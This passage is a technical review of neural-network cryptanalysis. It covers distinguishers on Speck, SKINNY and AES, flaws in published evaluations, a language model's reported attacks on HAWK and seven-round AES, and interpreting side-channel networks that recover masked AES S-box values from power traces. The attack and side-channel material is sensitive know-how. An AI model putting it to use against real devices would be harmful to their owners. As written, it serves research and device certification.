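Linear masks with few bits are often easier to extend, so Peyrin and colleagues next changed the training to favour a first layer that uses few bits at a time. They trained the network 30 times, and the experts' linear mask was among the candidates from the first layer in 9 of those runs.

This is far more often than expected by chance. A 128-bit block has 8,256 linear masks of one or two bits, so even a list of 100 chosen at random would include a particular one only about once in 80 runs. Still, someone who trained a single network would probably have missed it. With only 30 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

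A cipher produces many biased XORs, which makes the variation less surprising. Chen and colleagues' 785 examples on five-round Speck32/64 overlap heavily, so a network can probably reach about the same accuracy using different subsets of them. A feature found in one run may therefore be a real property of the cipher but unnecessary for the task. Interpretability researchers who examine only one trained model cannot tell whether the feature is necessary.

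Even when the experts' linear mask appeared in the first layer, the network's output depended more on other masks with stronger correlations over eight rounds. As with probing, a feature's presence in the network did not mean that the output depended heavily on it.

The linear masks that the readout returned did have strong correlations over the eight rounds on which the researchers trained the network, and weighting them heavily was sensible for that task, so the readout was not at fault. The experts were solving a different problem, with five more rounds at the end. On SKINNY, the training task and the classical result concerned the same property over the same number of rounds, so what the network learned could carry over directly.

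An interpretability method can therefore describe the network correctly without returning the experts' choice of mask. Someone who wants useful linear masks could train several networks, pool their candidates and rank them with classical tools. If each run has a 30% chance of finding the experts' choice, ten runs would include it about 97% of the time, but ranking the candidates would still require analyzing the last five rounds.

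## Small AES, more rounds and disputed gains: where the networks learn little

Neural distinguishers have done much worse on AES, the most widely used block cipher, than on Speck, Simon or SKINNY. Even on Speck, progress beyond eight rounds has been slow, and some reported gains have not held up when other researchers checked them.

### A 16-bit version of AES

AES-128 arranges its 128-bit block in a four-by-four grid of bytes and encrypts it in ten rounds. Each round applies an S-box to every byte, rotates the rows, mixes each column (except in the last round), and XORs a round key into the block. Benamira and colleagues tried Gohr's approach on two scaled-down versions with a two-by-two grid. The smaller version has four-bit cells, so its block is only 16 bits.

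At three rounds, a network trained on 32,768 pairs reached 61.0% accuracy. A difference table built from the same number of pairs reached 62.3%, even though that many pairs could fill at most half of its 65,536 cells. A complete table, which is easy to compute for such a small cipher, would presumably have done better.

The researchers then made 100 random pairs for every possible difference and looked at the network's scores. The scores for each difference clustered around a central value, which suggests that the network relied almost entirely on the difference. A classifier that used only the difference would have given all 100 pairs the same score, so the spread means that the network also responded a little to the values of the ciphertexts.

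Those values are useless if the round keys are independent. AES ends by XORing a key into the whole block, so by the same argument as for Simon, all the useful information in a ciphertext pair is in its difference. On Speck, the network beat the difference table by using a known value in the last addition. AES has no such value, so a network can at best match the complete table.

On the larger version, with 8-bit cells and a 32-bit block, the networks learned nothing significant. Speck32/64 has the same block size, so block size alone does not explain the failure.

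### S-boxes and mixing

Because long carries are unlikely in Speck's additions, a few simple differences stay common for several rounds.

The AES S-box has no such high-probability differences. Any input difference can lead to 127 output differences, and the most likely has a probability of only 1/64. If one byte of a column differs, the mixing step makes all four differ. The next row rotation moves these four bytes into four different columns, so all 16 bytes differ after the second round.

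Zhang, Wang and Lu, in *Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis on AES*, trained a version of Gohr's network on the real AES-128, with ten million pairs that differed in a single plaintext byte. At two rounds the network was almost always right. This task is easy because two rounds can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2¹²⁸ possible differences. The first round can produce 127, and for each of those, the four active S-boxes in the second round can each produce 127, which gives at most 127⁵, or about 33 billion.

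The network needed only two bytes of each ciphertext to do this, while a network given one byte learned nothing. The researchers could explain why two bytes were enough. If only one byte of a column differs before the column is mixed, and it differs by d, then one of the two bytes differs by d afterward and the other by 2 · d, using the multiplication AES defines for bytes. One difference therefore determines the other, whereas two random differences would fit this relation only one time in 256.

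At three rounds, without the mixing in the last round, the network accepted every real pair but rejected only about one random pair in 16, for an accuracy of about 53%. With four bytes of each ciphertext, it rejected about one random pair in 64, and with two bytes, about one in 128. Zhang, Wang and Lu concluded that the network had learned some characteristic that all real pairs share, but they did not identify it.

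The structure of AES suggests a very simple one. After two rounds all 16 bytes differ, and an S-box never turns two different inputs into the same output, so after the third round all 16 bytes still differ. In a random pair, each byte has a chance of 1/256 of being the same in both ciphertexts. The chance that this happens to at least one of 16 bytes is

1 − (255/256)¹⁶ ≈ 0.061

or about one in 16. For four bytes the same formula gives one in 64, and for two bytes one in 128, so it matches all three results. The network probably learned to reject a pair if any byte of the difference is zero.

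This rule leaves some of the structure in the data unused. In each column, the four differences that enter the last S-boxes are fixed multiples of a single byte. Each S-box can turn its input difference into only about half of all output differences, so some combinations of four output differences are more common than others. A classifier that exploited this would reject more random pairs than the network did, but it would need the S-box's difference table, which the network apparently did not learn from ten million examples.

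### Eight rounds of Speck

On Speck, the signal fades more gradually. The accuracy of Gohr's networks falls from 92.9% at five rounds to 51.4% at eight, and a signal that weak is hard to learn from. In a thousand pairs, a rule that is right 51.4% of the time gets 514 right on average, compared with 500 for guessing, but either number typically varies by about 16 by chance. Training must also distinguish that rule from all the others that happen to fit those thousand pairs slightly better than chance.

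Gohr got around this by starting with an easier task. As Gerault and colleagues describe it, he first trained the network on pairs that began with the difference most likely to occur some rounds into the cipher. He then retrained it on the full eight rounds with a billion examples, 100 times as many as the other networks had received.

More recent attempts show that there is little room left for improvement. In 2025, a team at the Technical University of Darmstadt tried several ways to improve the training and summarised them in *Exploring Future Directions of Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, a project report published by HKHLR, a network of computing centres in the German state of Hesse. Generating fresh pairs throughout the training, instead of reusing a fixed set, made training steadier but barely improved accuracy. The team also trained networks on eight- and nine-round ciphertexts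 that they had filtered to make the task easier, then gradually removed the filter. At eight rounds, the early gains shrank until the network was about as good as existing ones. At nine rounds, they disappeared in the last phase, which used unfiltered data.

### Nine rounds and a theory of what is learnable

*Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a neural distinguisher for nine rounds of Speck32/64 and describes it as the first improvement on this cipher since 2019. The preprint, revised in February 2026, also proposes a theory of what such networks can learn.

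The theory concerns rules in "conjunctive parity form". A parity is an XOR of selected bits and a conjunction is an AND, so a rule of this kind requires several XOR conditions to hold at once. For a four-bit input x₁x₂x₃x₄, an example would be

x₁ ⊕ x₃ = 0 and x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄ = 1

The input 1010 meets both conditions, but 1011 meets only the first, so the rule rejects it. Each condition halves the number of inputs that pass, which leaves four of the 16.

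Many familiar distinguishers fit this description. A linear mask is a single XOR condition. A truncated differential that fixes 12 bits is a conjunction of 12 conditions, each on the XOR of two ciphertext bits, and a complete 32-bit difference is a conjunction of 32. The eight equations for SKINNY have the same form. The test in Speck for whether the known input y of the last addition ends in 10 does too, because each bit of y is the XOR of two ciphertext bits.

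Yuan and colleagues prove that, in their model of cryptanalysis, every rule of this kind can be learned in sub-exponential time. Trying every combination of n bits takes exponential time, 2^n steps. Sub-exponential time grows more slowly, for instance as 2^√n. For n = 64, 2^n is about 18 billion billion and 2^√n is 256, although real bounds also contain constants that can make them much larger.

Noise makes the XORs hard to find. If every example obeyed the rule, a computer could find them by solving linear equations, as Hwang and colleagues did for SKINNY. In the distinguishing game, some random pairs obey the rule by chance and many real pairs break it, and even a few wrong equations spoil the solution.

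The theorem is encouraging for neural cryptanalysis because it shows that learning such a rule need not take exponential time. It does not show that ordinary training of Gohr's network will find the rule. It describes how learning time grows with the size of the problem, so it does not establish whether ten million pairs are enough for a particular cipher. The rule also has to exist and be strong enough to detect, and every rule becomes weaker after more rounds. Nor does the theorem show that networks cannot learn other kinds of rules.

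The nine-round result is experimental and does not follow from the theorem, though the analysis suggested how to get it. Yuan and colleagues process the ciphertexts before giving them to the network, which leaves it a simpler task.

Nine rounds is a record only for distinguishers that use a network for every round. *Keeping classical distinguisher and neural distinguisher in balance* describes combined distinguishers, in which a conventional differential covers the first rounds and a network covers the rest. An earlier combined distinguisher for nine rounds of Speck32/64 needed 2²⁰ data, which the paper reduces to 2¹⁸. According to the paper, the main weakness of purely neural distinguishers is that they cannot cover as many rounds as conventional ones.

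### Several pairs at once

A popular way to raise accuracy is to have the network classify several ciphertext pairs together, all real or all random. In the same paper as their explanation of Gohr's network, Benamira and colleagues reported that this raised accuracy on seven-round Speck from 61.2% with one pair to 80.8% with ten and 99.7% with 100. They called this a major improvement over Gohr's work.

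Most of the increase should be expected from having more evidence. Suppose a network scores three independent pairs 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, and the scores are accurate probabilities. The odds that each pair is real are then 1.5, 1.5 and about 2.33. Their product is 5.25, or a probability of 0.84 that all three are real. Combining scores this way takes no additional training, and Gohr had already done something similar in 2019.

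Neumann and colleagues, including Gohr, used this as the baseline. They said that papers commonly make the mistake of comparing a network that receives many pairs with one that receives a single pair. They found that the gains from training on several pairs at once were "at most marginal, if not non-existent".

The results of Benamira and colleagues point the same way. They tried both methods, averaging the scores of a single-pair network and training a new network on whole groups, and the new network did slightly worse:

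| Speck rounds | Pairs in a group | Average of single-pair scores | Network trained on groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 6 | 5 | 95.4% | 93.3% |
| 6 | 10 | 99.0% | 97.7% |

This baseline also casts doubt on the highest figure for eight rounds of Speck in the survey by Gerault and colleagues. They list an accuracy of 93.9% for a network by Chen and colleagues that receives 64 ciphertexts, or 32 pairs, at a time. The best estimate of what anyone can achieve with a single eight-round pair is the 51.87% that Bao and colleagues calculated, which means a total variation distance of about 0.037. For 32 independent pairs, the distance cannot exceed

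1 − (1 − 0.037)³² ≈ 0.70

so the accuracy cannot exceed about 85%, and in practice it should be far lower. Either the pairs are not independent, for example because they share a key, or there is an error somewhere. The figure would fit seven rounds well, since averaging gave Benamira and colleagues 80.8% for ten pairs and 96.7% for fifty.

Pairs encrypted under the same key could contain information that multiplying the odds misses. But according to the survey, Chen and colleagues noted that their network did not seem to learn anything new from seeing several pairs together. In 2026, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues wrote in *Related-Key Multi-Pair Neural Distinguishers* that the statistical origin of the signal in such networks "remains insufficiently understood".

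### Faults in the evaluations

The 2024 edition of the survey also found "severe methodological issues" in some peer-reviewed papers. One of these papers claims to distinguish all 28 rounds of GIFT-64 with over 90% accuracy, and the full PRIDE cipher with 100%, using a simple network and about a million samples. Gerault and colleagues responded that a claim to have broken a reputable modern cipher in full requires extraordinary evidence, which the paper does not provide.

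Other errors are more ordinary. One group claimed a seven-round distinguisher for a version of GIFT because their network was right 64.9% of the time on the pairs it had trained on. It scored 50.02% on new pairs, so it had only memorised the training data. Another group used only 10,000 samples, and one of their networks scored 92% in training and 25% in testing. The survey lists four input differences for this work, so guessing would also score 25%. A third group reported 53% accuracy for a quantum neural network on five rounds of Speck, but they tested it on only 1,000 samples, and chance typically shifts a score by 1.6 percentage points in a test that small.

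Most papers don't take enough care with small gains. Gohr trained his network for 200 passes over the data and measured its accuracy on a million validation pairs after each pass. He kept the best version and tested it again on fresh pairs. Without that last test, a useless network could appear to work, because the best of 200 versions guessing independently would score about 50.14% on the validation pairs. Many of the papers in the survey report only validation accuracy, and most give no margins of error.

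By February 2025, 238 works had cited Gohr's paper. The updated *Survey* by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues reviews 71 papers on neural distinguishers and still lists comparability among the field's main problems.

### One method for many ciphers

Bellini and colleagues built a pipeline that covers many ciphers without an expert having to adapt it, which makes comparison easier. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random input differences, then keeps and varies the promising ones. The pipeline then trains the network DBitNet on the best difference, beginning with few rounds and using each trained network as the starting point for the next round. DBitNet's layers combine distant bits as well as neighbouring ones.

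| Cipher | Rounds reached | Full number of rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speck32/64 | 8 | 22 | 51.4% |
| Simon32/64 | 11 | 32 | 51.8% |
| PRESENT | 9 | 31 | 50.9% |
| KATAN32 | 69 | 254 | 50.5% |
| GIMLI | 11 | 24 | 52.7% |

Three of AES's ten rounds is a similar share, so AES is not an exception by this measure. S-boxes alone do not prevent the networks from learning, because they also learn from PRESENT, which uses S-boxes. But PRESENT's S-boxes have only four bits, and the cipher moves bits to new positions instead of mixing them, so differences spread more slowly than in AES.

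At an accuracy of 50.9%, about ten thousand pairs would be enough to tell nine-round PRESENT from random data with some confidence. The survey compares this result with the best single differential route through nine rounds, which has a probability of 2⁻³⁶, so an analyst who relied on that route alone would need tens of billions of pairs. Neural distinguishers do best when there is little data. Gerault (2025), in *Automating Neural Cryptanalysis*, shows how to run the whole pipeline in CLAASP, an open-source library for analysing ciphers.

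*Representation vs. Architecture in Neural Differential Distinguishers* (2026) compares two forms of input, a single ciphertext difference and a matrix of several differences, on GIFT-64, RECTANGLE-64, PRESENT-64 and Speck64/128. Shahrbejari and Atani trained three types of network on each form under the same conditions. The choice of input affected accuracy more consistently than the choice of network, and deeper networks often added little or began to memorise the training data.

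Part of this advantage again comes from having more evidence, because the matrix contains more ciphertexts. But the matrix often, though not always, kept its advantage when both forms had the same total number of ciphertexts. The advantage also appeared with a simple linear classifier. The input mattered for Simon too, where networks improved when researchers undid the last round for them.

### Findings in words

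In July 2026, a different kind of AI, the large language model Claude Mythos Preview, produced new results on AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presents two attacks that the company's researchers found with the model. One is against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other improves on an existing attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, and is 200 to 800 times faster according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026).

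Neither result endangers systems in use. Callas (2026), in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, notes that the AES attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ data, which nobody will ever collect. The attack on HAWK recovered a key in under four hours, but only for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) nevertheless calls the AES result noteworthy because new results on AES are rare. He says the HAWK attack lowers the estimated security of the larger HAWK-512 from 128 bits to at most 108.

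The model did most of the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that each attack cost roughly $100,000 and that the human researchers mainly managed the project, wrote simple prompts and verified the results. Willison (2026) notes that they intervened mainly to encourage the model to keep going and to look for something worth publishing.

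The same project produced CryptanalysisBench, a set of tests for language models that Anthropic developed with ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and the University of Haifa. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the benchmark's developers as saying that some of the attacks already found with it are new, as far as they know. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (5 December 2026) reported that unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption.

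The language model's findings came as written arguments, so cryptographers could read them, look for mistakes and reuse the ideas. Gohr's finding, by contrast, consisted of about 100,000 weights, and it took four years to put most of it into words.

The written attack is in one respect harder to check than a neural distinguisher, which anyone can test in minutes by generating fresh pairs and counting its correct answers. The attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ plaintexts, too many for anyone to run it, so confidence in it depends on the argument and on experiments with smaller parts. Anthropic's paper on AES, which Aumasson quotes, therefore recommends formalising the attack techniques that cryptographers use. A readable attack also does not explain how the language model came up with it, which is as hard to see in the model's weights as in any other network's.

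### What a failure leaves open

The seven-round attack shows that AES has usable structure well beyond the three rounds where the network found a little. A neural distinguisher of Gohr's type could not have learned that structure from examples, because it trains on about ten million pairs (roughly 2²³) and the attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ plaintexts.

Integral properties have the same problem, as Zhang and colleagues explain in their work on SKINNY. Covering more rounds usually requires more active plaintext bits, and each extra active bit doubles the size of every training example. No network could train on examples anywhere near the size that their 11-round distinguisher requires.

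Networks also fail to learn structure in their training data, as Gohr's design did on eight rounds of Speck until he changed how he trained it.

Early tests of language models led to a similar mistake. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, March 2026) reviewed a benchmark in which none of 18 models decrypted any message protected by a modern cipher. It attributed the failures to fundamental limits of the models' architecture that more training or larger models would not overcome. But the ciphers were properly implemented, and no human expert can decrypt such messages either. Four months later, a language model improved an attack on reduced AES.

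Aumasson thinks it may be more significant that Mythos Preview found no stronger attack on AES. The failure is some evidence of the cipher's strength, as are decades of failed attempts by human experts, but neither rules out an attack nobody has thought of.

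## Networks that recover AES S-box values from power measurements

Networks have learned very little from AES ciphertexts, but they can learn a great deal from measurements of the hardware that produces them. A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the data it is processing, so a recording of it, called a power trace, contains information about values that never appear in the ciphertext. This leak is a weakness of the device, and *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* likewise describes AES itself as secure but its physical implementations as leaky.

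In this field, called side-channel analysis, a network receives a trace with hundreds or thousands of measurements from one encryption and predicts a value tied to the S-box. In its first round, AES XORs each plaintext byte p with a key byte k and looks up the result in the S-box:

v = S(p ⊕ k)

Researchers train the network on a device whose keys they know, so they can calculate the correct v for every trace. Laboratories that certify secure devices use the same techniques. They want explanations of the networks because a network's success proves that a device leaks, but doesn't show which operation the engineers should fix.

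### Two random shares

To avoid handling v directly, a protected device draws a random byte r for each encryption and works with two shares, r and v ⊕ r, whose XOR is v. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any byte, whatever v is, so it reveals nothing about v.

Any network that predicts v better than chance must therefore use information about both shares, unless the device also leaks v directly. Researchers know this before they examine the network's internals, much as they know in advance what a network can use on Simon. The training labels usually contain only v, so the network has to learn to use the shares without being given their values.

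ASCAD, the main public benchmark since 2018, contains recordings of AES-128 running on a small 8-bit chip, with the plaintexts, the keys and the random values the chip used. From these, researchers can calculate both shares for every trace and use a signal-to-noise ratio to find when each share leaks. This ratio compares how much a measurement varies with the share's value to how much it varies for other reasons.

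In *Can KANs Do It?*, Yoshida, Karayalcin and Picek plotted this ratio for the third byte of the block, the first one that ASCAD's implementation protects. The shares produced clear peaks, while v produced almost none. The chip splits v in two ways. Around the S-box it uses the same r for all 16 bytes, and in the linear steps it uses a separate r for each byte. The shares from the linear steps leak more strongly.

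With these records, researchers can test whether a network's activations contain each share. Perin, Wu and Picek (2022), in *I Know What Your Layers Did*, measured how much information about the shares each layer held, to find where the network combines them. Researchers who found a pattern inside a Speck network first had to work out what it might represent, whereas here they have a short list of candidates and a recorded value for each in every trace. But a network need not represent the two shares separately, since it could combine the measurements straight away and keep only the result.

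### Sudden jumps in training

Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025), in *It's Not Just a Phase*, tried to recover the shares from a network's activations without using the recorded values. They presented the work at the NeurIPS conference under the title *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*. They examined plain fully connected networks on three datasets:

| Dataset | Recording | Network | Improvement on new traces |
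|---|---|---|---|
| CHES_CTF | power, 32-bit chip | 4 layers of 40 units | two jumps, at passes 15–40 and 70–85 |
| ESHARD | electromagnetic, 32-bit chip | 4 layers of 40 units | one jump, at pass 4 |
| ASCAD | electromagnetic, 8-bit chip | 6 layers of 100 units | one jump at passes 8–12, then a small gain until pass 25 |

(A pass is one run through the training data. Yoshida and colleagues describe the ASCAD recordings as power traces.)

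Each network trained for a while without getting better on new traces, then improved abruptly. This plateau makes sense when the task requires two shares, because learning about one share doesn't help until the network has also learned something about the other.

The researchers used the jumps to narrow their search. Right after each jump, they grouped the traces by correct label and compared the network's average outputs to see which labels it had just begun to distinguish. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, so that two or three coordinates can represent dozens of units.

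On CHES_CTF, the network predicts the Hamming weight of v, the number of 1s in the byte, which ranges from 0 to 8. Its outputs separated high weights from low ones after the first jump, and also separated even weights from odd ones after the second. Both distinctions follow from the Hamming weights of the shares.

If both shares, r and v ⊕ r, contain few 1s, or both contain many, they agree at most positions and their XOR, v, contains few 1s. If one share contains few and the other many, v contains many. In a plot of two principal components of the first layer, traces where v had a low weight (few 1s) lay along one diagonal, and traces where v had a high weight lay along the other. This is the expected pattern if one component followed the weight of r and the other the weight of v ⊕ r.

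The even-odd distinction is exact. Write w for the Hamming weight and c for the number of positions where both shares have a 1:

w(v) = w(r) + w(v ⊕ r) − 2c

Since 2c is always even, w(v) is even exactly when the shares' weights add up to an even number. After the second jump, the plot showed a grid of alternating even and odd regions with about nine steps per side, which matches the nine possible weights.

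Even when the weights of both shares are known exactly, many values of v remain possible. For example, both shares have four 1s in 4,900 of the 65,536 possible combinations. Among these, v has weight 4 in 2,520, weight 2 or 6 in 2,240, and weight 0 or 8 in 140.

### Holding one share fixed

The grid is only a correlation between activations and labels, so the researchers tested it by activation patching, which means replacing part of a network's internal activity while it processes an input and observing the effect on the output.

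They set one of the two components to the edge of the grid, where its share appeared to have weight 0. The only byte with weight 0 is 00000000, and XORing it with the other share leaves that share unchanged. If the explanation is right, the patched network should output the weight of the other share instead of the weight of v.

They ranked the traces by the patched output and assigned weights in the proportions found in random bytes, with weight 0 for the first 1/256 of the traces, weight 1 for the next 8/256, and so on. This gives the right proportions whatever the network does, so the proportions don't show what it does. The timing is much better evidence, because one set of recovered weights matched measurements from when the chip loads and prepares r, and the other matched later measurements, from when it handles v ⊕ r. On ESHARD, the researchers also compared the recovered weights with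 the actual ones, and the two formed closely matching patterns in the plot.

Perin and colleagues had already patched one share to 0 using the recorded shares, but Karayalçin and colleagues needed only v. They describe the result as recovering the shares, although on these two datasets they recovered only their Hamming weights. A byte's Hamming weight carries about 2.5 of its 8 bits of information. For example, 70 different bytes have weight 4.

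The patch itself warrants some caution. The researchers set the component to −20 because this value separated the traces most clearly in manual testing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing a direction in a network's activity can alter the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. The timing evidence establishes that the patched output depends on the other share, but it is less conclusive about how the unpatched network computes v. A stricter test would set the component to each of the nine weights in turn and check that the output changes as the XOR requires.

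On ESHARD, the network learned the high-low distinction but never the even-odd one. Karayalçin and colleagues see the shared first stage as evidence that networks trained on different targets learn the same features. But the two networks had the same design, and the two chips were of the same type and leaked in similar ways, so a shared solution is not very surprising.

### Four bits on ASCAD

In the harder ASCAD dataset, leakage does not follow the Hamming weight of the whole byte, and the network chooses among all 256 values of v. The researchers trained a linear probe for each bit of the S-box's input and output. The probes for the two lowest input bits became accurate during the jump, and those for the two lowest output bits followed, up to pass 25. Probes for the other bits did little better than guessing.

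The S-box is reversible, so knowing two input bits leaves 64 candidates for v, and two output bits reduce these to 16 on average. To test whether these four bits account for the network's predictions, the researchers trained another probe on the last layer to predict the four bits together, and spread its prediction evenly over the matching values of v. The result contained 2.47 bits of information about v, compared with 2.58 for the network. The four bits therefore account for nearly all the information about v in the network's predictions, whereas the readable replacement for the Speck network captured a much smaller share of that network's advantage. The comparison favors the probe, though, because the probe starts from the network's own last layer, so it describes what the network predicts but not how the network computes it.

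The principal components again formed grids, but with three rows and three columns, where two-bit shares should give four of each. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that two of the four possible values leak almost identically. If the overlap were complete, no method could identify a pair of input bits more than 62.5% of the time, or both pairs more than about 39% of the time. The probe was right 64% of the time, so the network must distinguish the overlapping values to some extent or use other leaks that the plots do not show.

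The patching experiments on ASCAD were only partly successful. Patching the input shares in the second layer, where the grid was clearly visible, did not work. The first layer turned out to contain a similar grid, and patching there did affect the output. The recovered values were related to the correct shares but fell into two or three groups instead of four, and the recovered input shares did not XOR to the correct input bits. The second-layer result is a useful warning that a clear and correctly labelled pattern may not provide a way to change the output.

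*Mechanistic Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Side-Channel Attacks* (Sips, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, applied most of the same methods to two other networks on ASCAD. These were a convolutional network, which scans the trace for local patterns, and a small fully connected network with three layers of 20 units. In both, probes reached about 60% accuracy for the two lowest input bits and stayed close to 50% for most others. The principal components showed two or three loose clusters for the input bits and hardly any for the output. Sips reports no patching results, so these patterns are only correlations.

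In the convolutional network, traces whose input bits were 00 lay close to those with 11, which fits the earlier explanation. Two shares that are each 01 or 10 XOR to 00 if they match and to 11 if they differ. If the chip's leakage makes 01 and 10 hard to tell apart in each share, the network has little basis for separating these two cases.

The choice of measurements is a more likely cause of Sips's weaker results than the differences in data, networks or training that Sips suggests. Sips used a window of 1,400 measurements, while Karayalçin and colleagues condensed a stretch of 20,000 into 2,000. The longer stretch probably included more moments at which the shares leak. Both studies used the same version of ASCAD, and although Sips describes these traces as free of strong bit biases, Sips's own probes single out the same two bits.

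### Networks made of readable curves

Yoshida and colleagues instead trained a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), a type of network that is easier to interpret. Each connection in a KAN applies a learned curve to its input, and each unit adds up the results. Anyone can plot the curves and, in a small network, see the whole computation.

The first experiments used simulated traces, in which each share leaks a single bit. The KAN learned to add the shares and pass the sum through a wavy curve that is high for odd sums and low for even ones. If the three shares are 1, 1 and 0, for example, the sum is 2, so the output is 0, which is their XOR. With more shares, the curve had more peaks.

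Next, they simulated two shares that leak their Hamming weights without noise, and had the KAN predict the last bit of v. This simulation has a known optimum. In a random byte of weight h, any given bit is 1 with probability h/8, so for shares of weights h₁ and h₂,

P(bit of v is 0) − P(bit of v is 1) = (1 − h₁/4) · (1 − h₂/4)

The best rule is to answer 0 if both weights are on the same side of 4 and 1 if they are on opposite sides. This rule is right 53.74% of the time, averaged over all bytes.

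The original KAN reached 53.63% accuracy. To make it more readable, Yoshida and colleagues replaced its input curves with straight lines, which lowered the accuracy to 53.10%, and then retrained it with a more flexible output curve, which raised it to 53.26%. The simplified network adds the two weights and bases its answer on the sum alone. It therefore cannot distinguish between pairs with the same sum, such as 5 and 5, which favours 0, and 3 and 7, which favours 1. Yoshida and colleagues give 53.74% as the best accuracy for this strategy, but the counts in their table yield 53.05%.

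The original KAN therefore probably used the two weights separately, and the simplification replaced its rule with a slightly worse one. Sampling error makes this uncertain, since the simplified network scored 0.2 percentage points above its theoretical maximum. If the researchers had known only that accuracy dropped a little, they would have had no reason to suspect that the rule had changed.

On real ASCAD traces, KANs predicted the last bit of v about as well as ordinary networks did:

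| ASCAD version | Ordinary network | KAN, whole trace | KAN, two chosen measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same key throughout | 60.46% | 61.18% | 56.79% |
| Varying keys in training | 58.00% | 59.17% | 55.33% |

The KANs in the last column are smaller networks, trained from scratch on only the two measurements at which the shares of the stronger pair leak most. They keep only about three fifths of the larger KANs' advantage over guessing. Their curves resembled those from the simulation, and Yoshida and colleagues concluded that KANs learn the same strategy from real traces. But the curves come only from the smaller networks. The researchers did not patch the larger KANs, and they needed the recorded shares to choose the two measurements.

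The recorded shares helped explain why even these small KANs beat the simulation's maximum of 53.74%. That maximum applies when all eight bits affect power consumption equally. When the researchers estimated each bit's effect from the traces, the last bit had the largest, and KANs tended to predict bits with larger effects better. With the same key throughout, a KAN trained on whole traces reached 61.3% for the last bit but no more than 54.8% for any other.

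### Attribution methods with a known answer

Because ASCAD records the shares, it can also be used to test attribution methods, which should point to the moments when the shares leak. In *LEAX*, Lei and Wressnegger (2025) found that several earlier methods mostly failed to identify these moments. For example, one network's scores for the correct key, averaged over many traces, highlighted measurements 200–300 and 600–700, where neither share leaks.

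Their own method scores each measurement by how much it favours one value of v over all the others, so anything that raises every value equally cancels out. They average these scores over many traces, separately for each of the 256 values. For a fully connected network, this produced two peaks, near measurements 180 and 514, which matched where the two shares leak. A common alternative, which multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it, missed the second peak.

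Yoshida and colleagues did find the right moments with a simple sensitivity score. This may have worked because their networks chose between only two answers, so evidence for one was always evidence against the other.

Lei and Wressnegger's method produces two opposite candidate explanations. To choose between them, they trained new networks on only the measurements that each candidate scored highest. With the correct candidate, the new networks succeeded until the selection became so strict that it excluded the measurements near 180. They then failed because only one share was left, and one share alone does not reveal the S-box value. Successful retraining shows that the selected measurements contain enough information, but the original network may have used others.

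This matters most where a device leaks the same value several times. In another dataset, DPA_v4, three groups of measurements reveal the same S-box value, and networks succeeded when trained on the measurements selected by either candidate. The records show where information is available, but a network may ignore some of it.

### What the recordings do not contain

Karayalçin and colleagues had to intervene inside the network instead of on its input, because researchers can't repeat a physical encryption with one share changed and the noise unchanged. When studying a Speck network, they can simply change one bit and run the cipher again. A single prediction from a power trace is also often barely better than a guess, so Karayalçin and colleagues had to look at averages over many traces, which can easily hide exceptions to an explanation.

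The process that produces the data is also only partly known. The code specifies the shares exactly, but researchers have to estimate how the chip turns them into measurements. Karayalçin and colleagues knew beforehand that ESHARD leaks Hamming weights and strongly suspected that CHES_CTF does too, so finding Hamming weights inside the networks was less surprising than it might seem. Without an exact model of the leak, nobody can calculate the best possible accuracy on real traces. Researchers can calculate it for Simon from a difference table, but for power measurements they can do so only in the simulations.

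An explanation of how a network works can still gain support by leading to a better network. In *Black Box to Blueprint*, Hajra and Mukhopadhyay (2025) traced how leakage from the shares travels through the layers of a transformer and combines into v. They found that the transformer's attention mechanism had trouble with long traces, and they introduced a setting that controls how the attention layers are initialized. On traces with up to 250,000 measurements, the adjusted network succeeded with three traces where the original had failed with 5,000. The improvement supports their diagnosis, though changing a network's initialization can also help for unrelated reasons.

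## Cipher networks compared with other tests of interpretability

An explanation of a neural network can sound plausible, predict the network's output well and still be wrong about how the network works. Interpretability researchers have no agreed way to catch such mistakes. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) describes the standards for judging explanations as ad hoc, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) still lists the lack of a precise notion of a valid interpretation among the field's main difficulties. Researchers have therefore looked for networks whose workings they already partly know, so that they can check explanations against them. The cipher networks could also be used this way, but they would test different things from the networks already in use.

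### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the XOR of two bits. The network is small enough for a computer to check the possible explanations one by one.

Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that does the task by itself, and then interpret its units. Méloux and colleagues checked every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the units' activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, about 45,500 in total.

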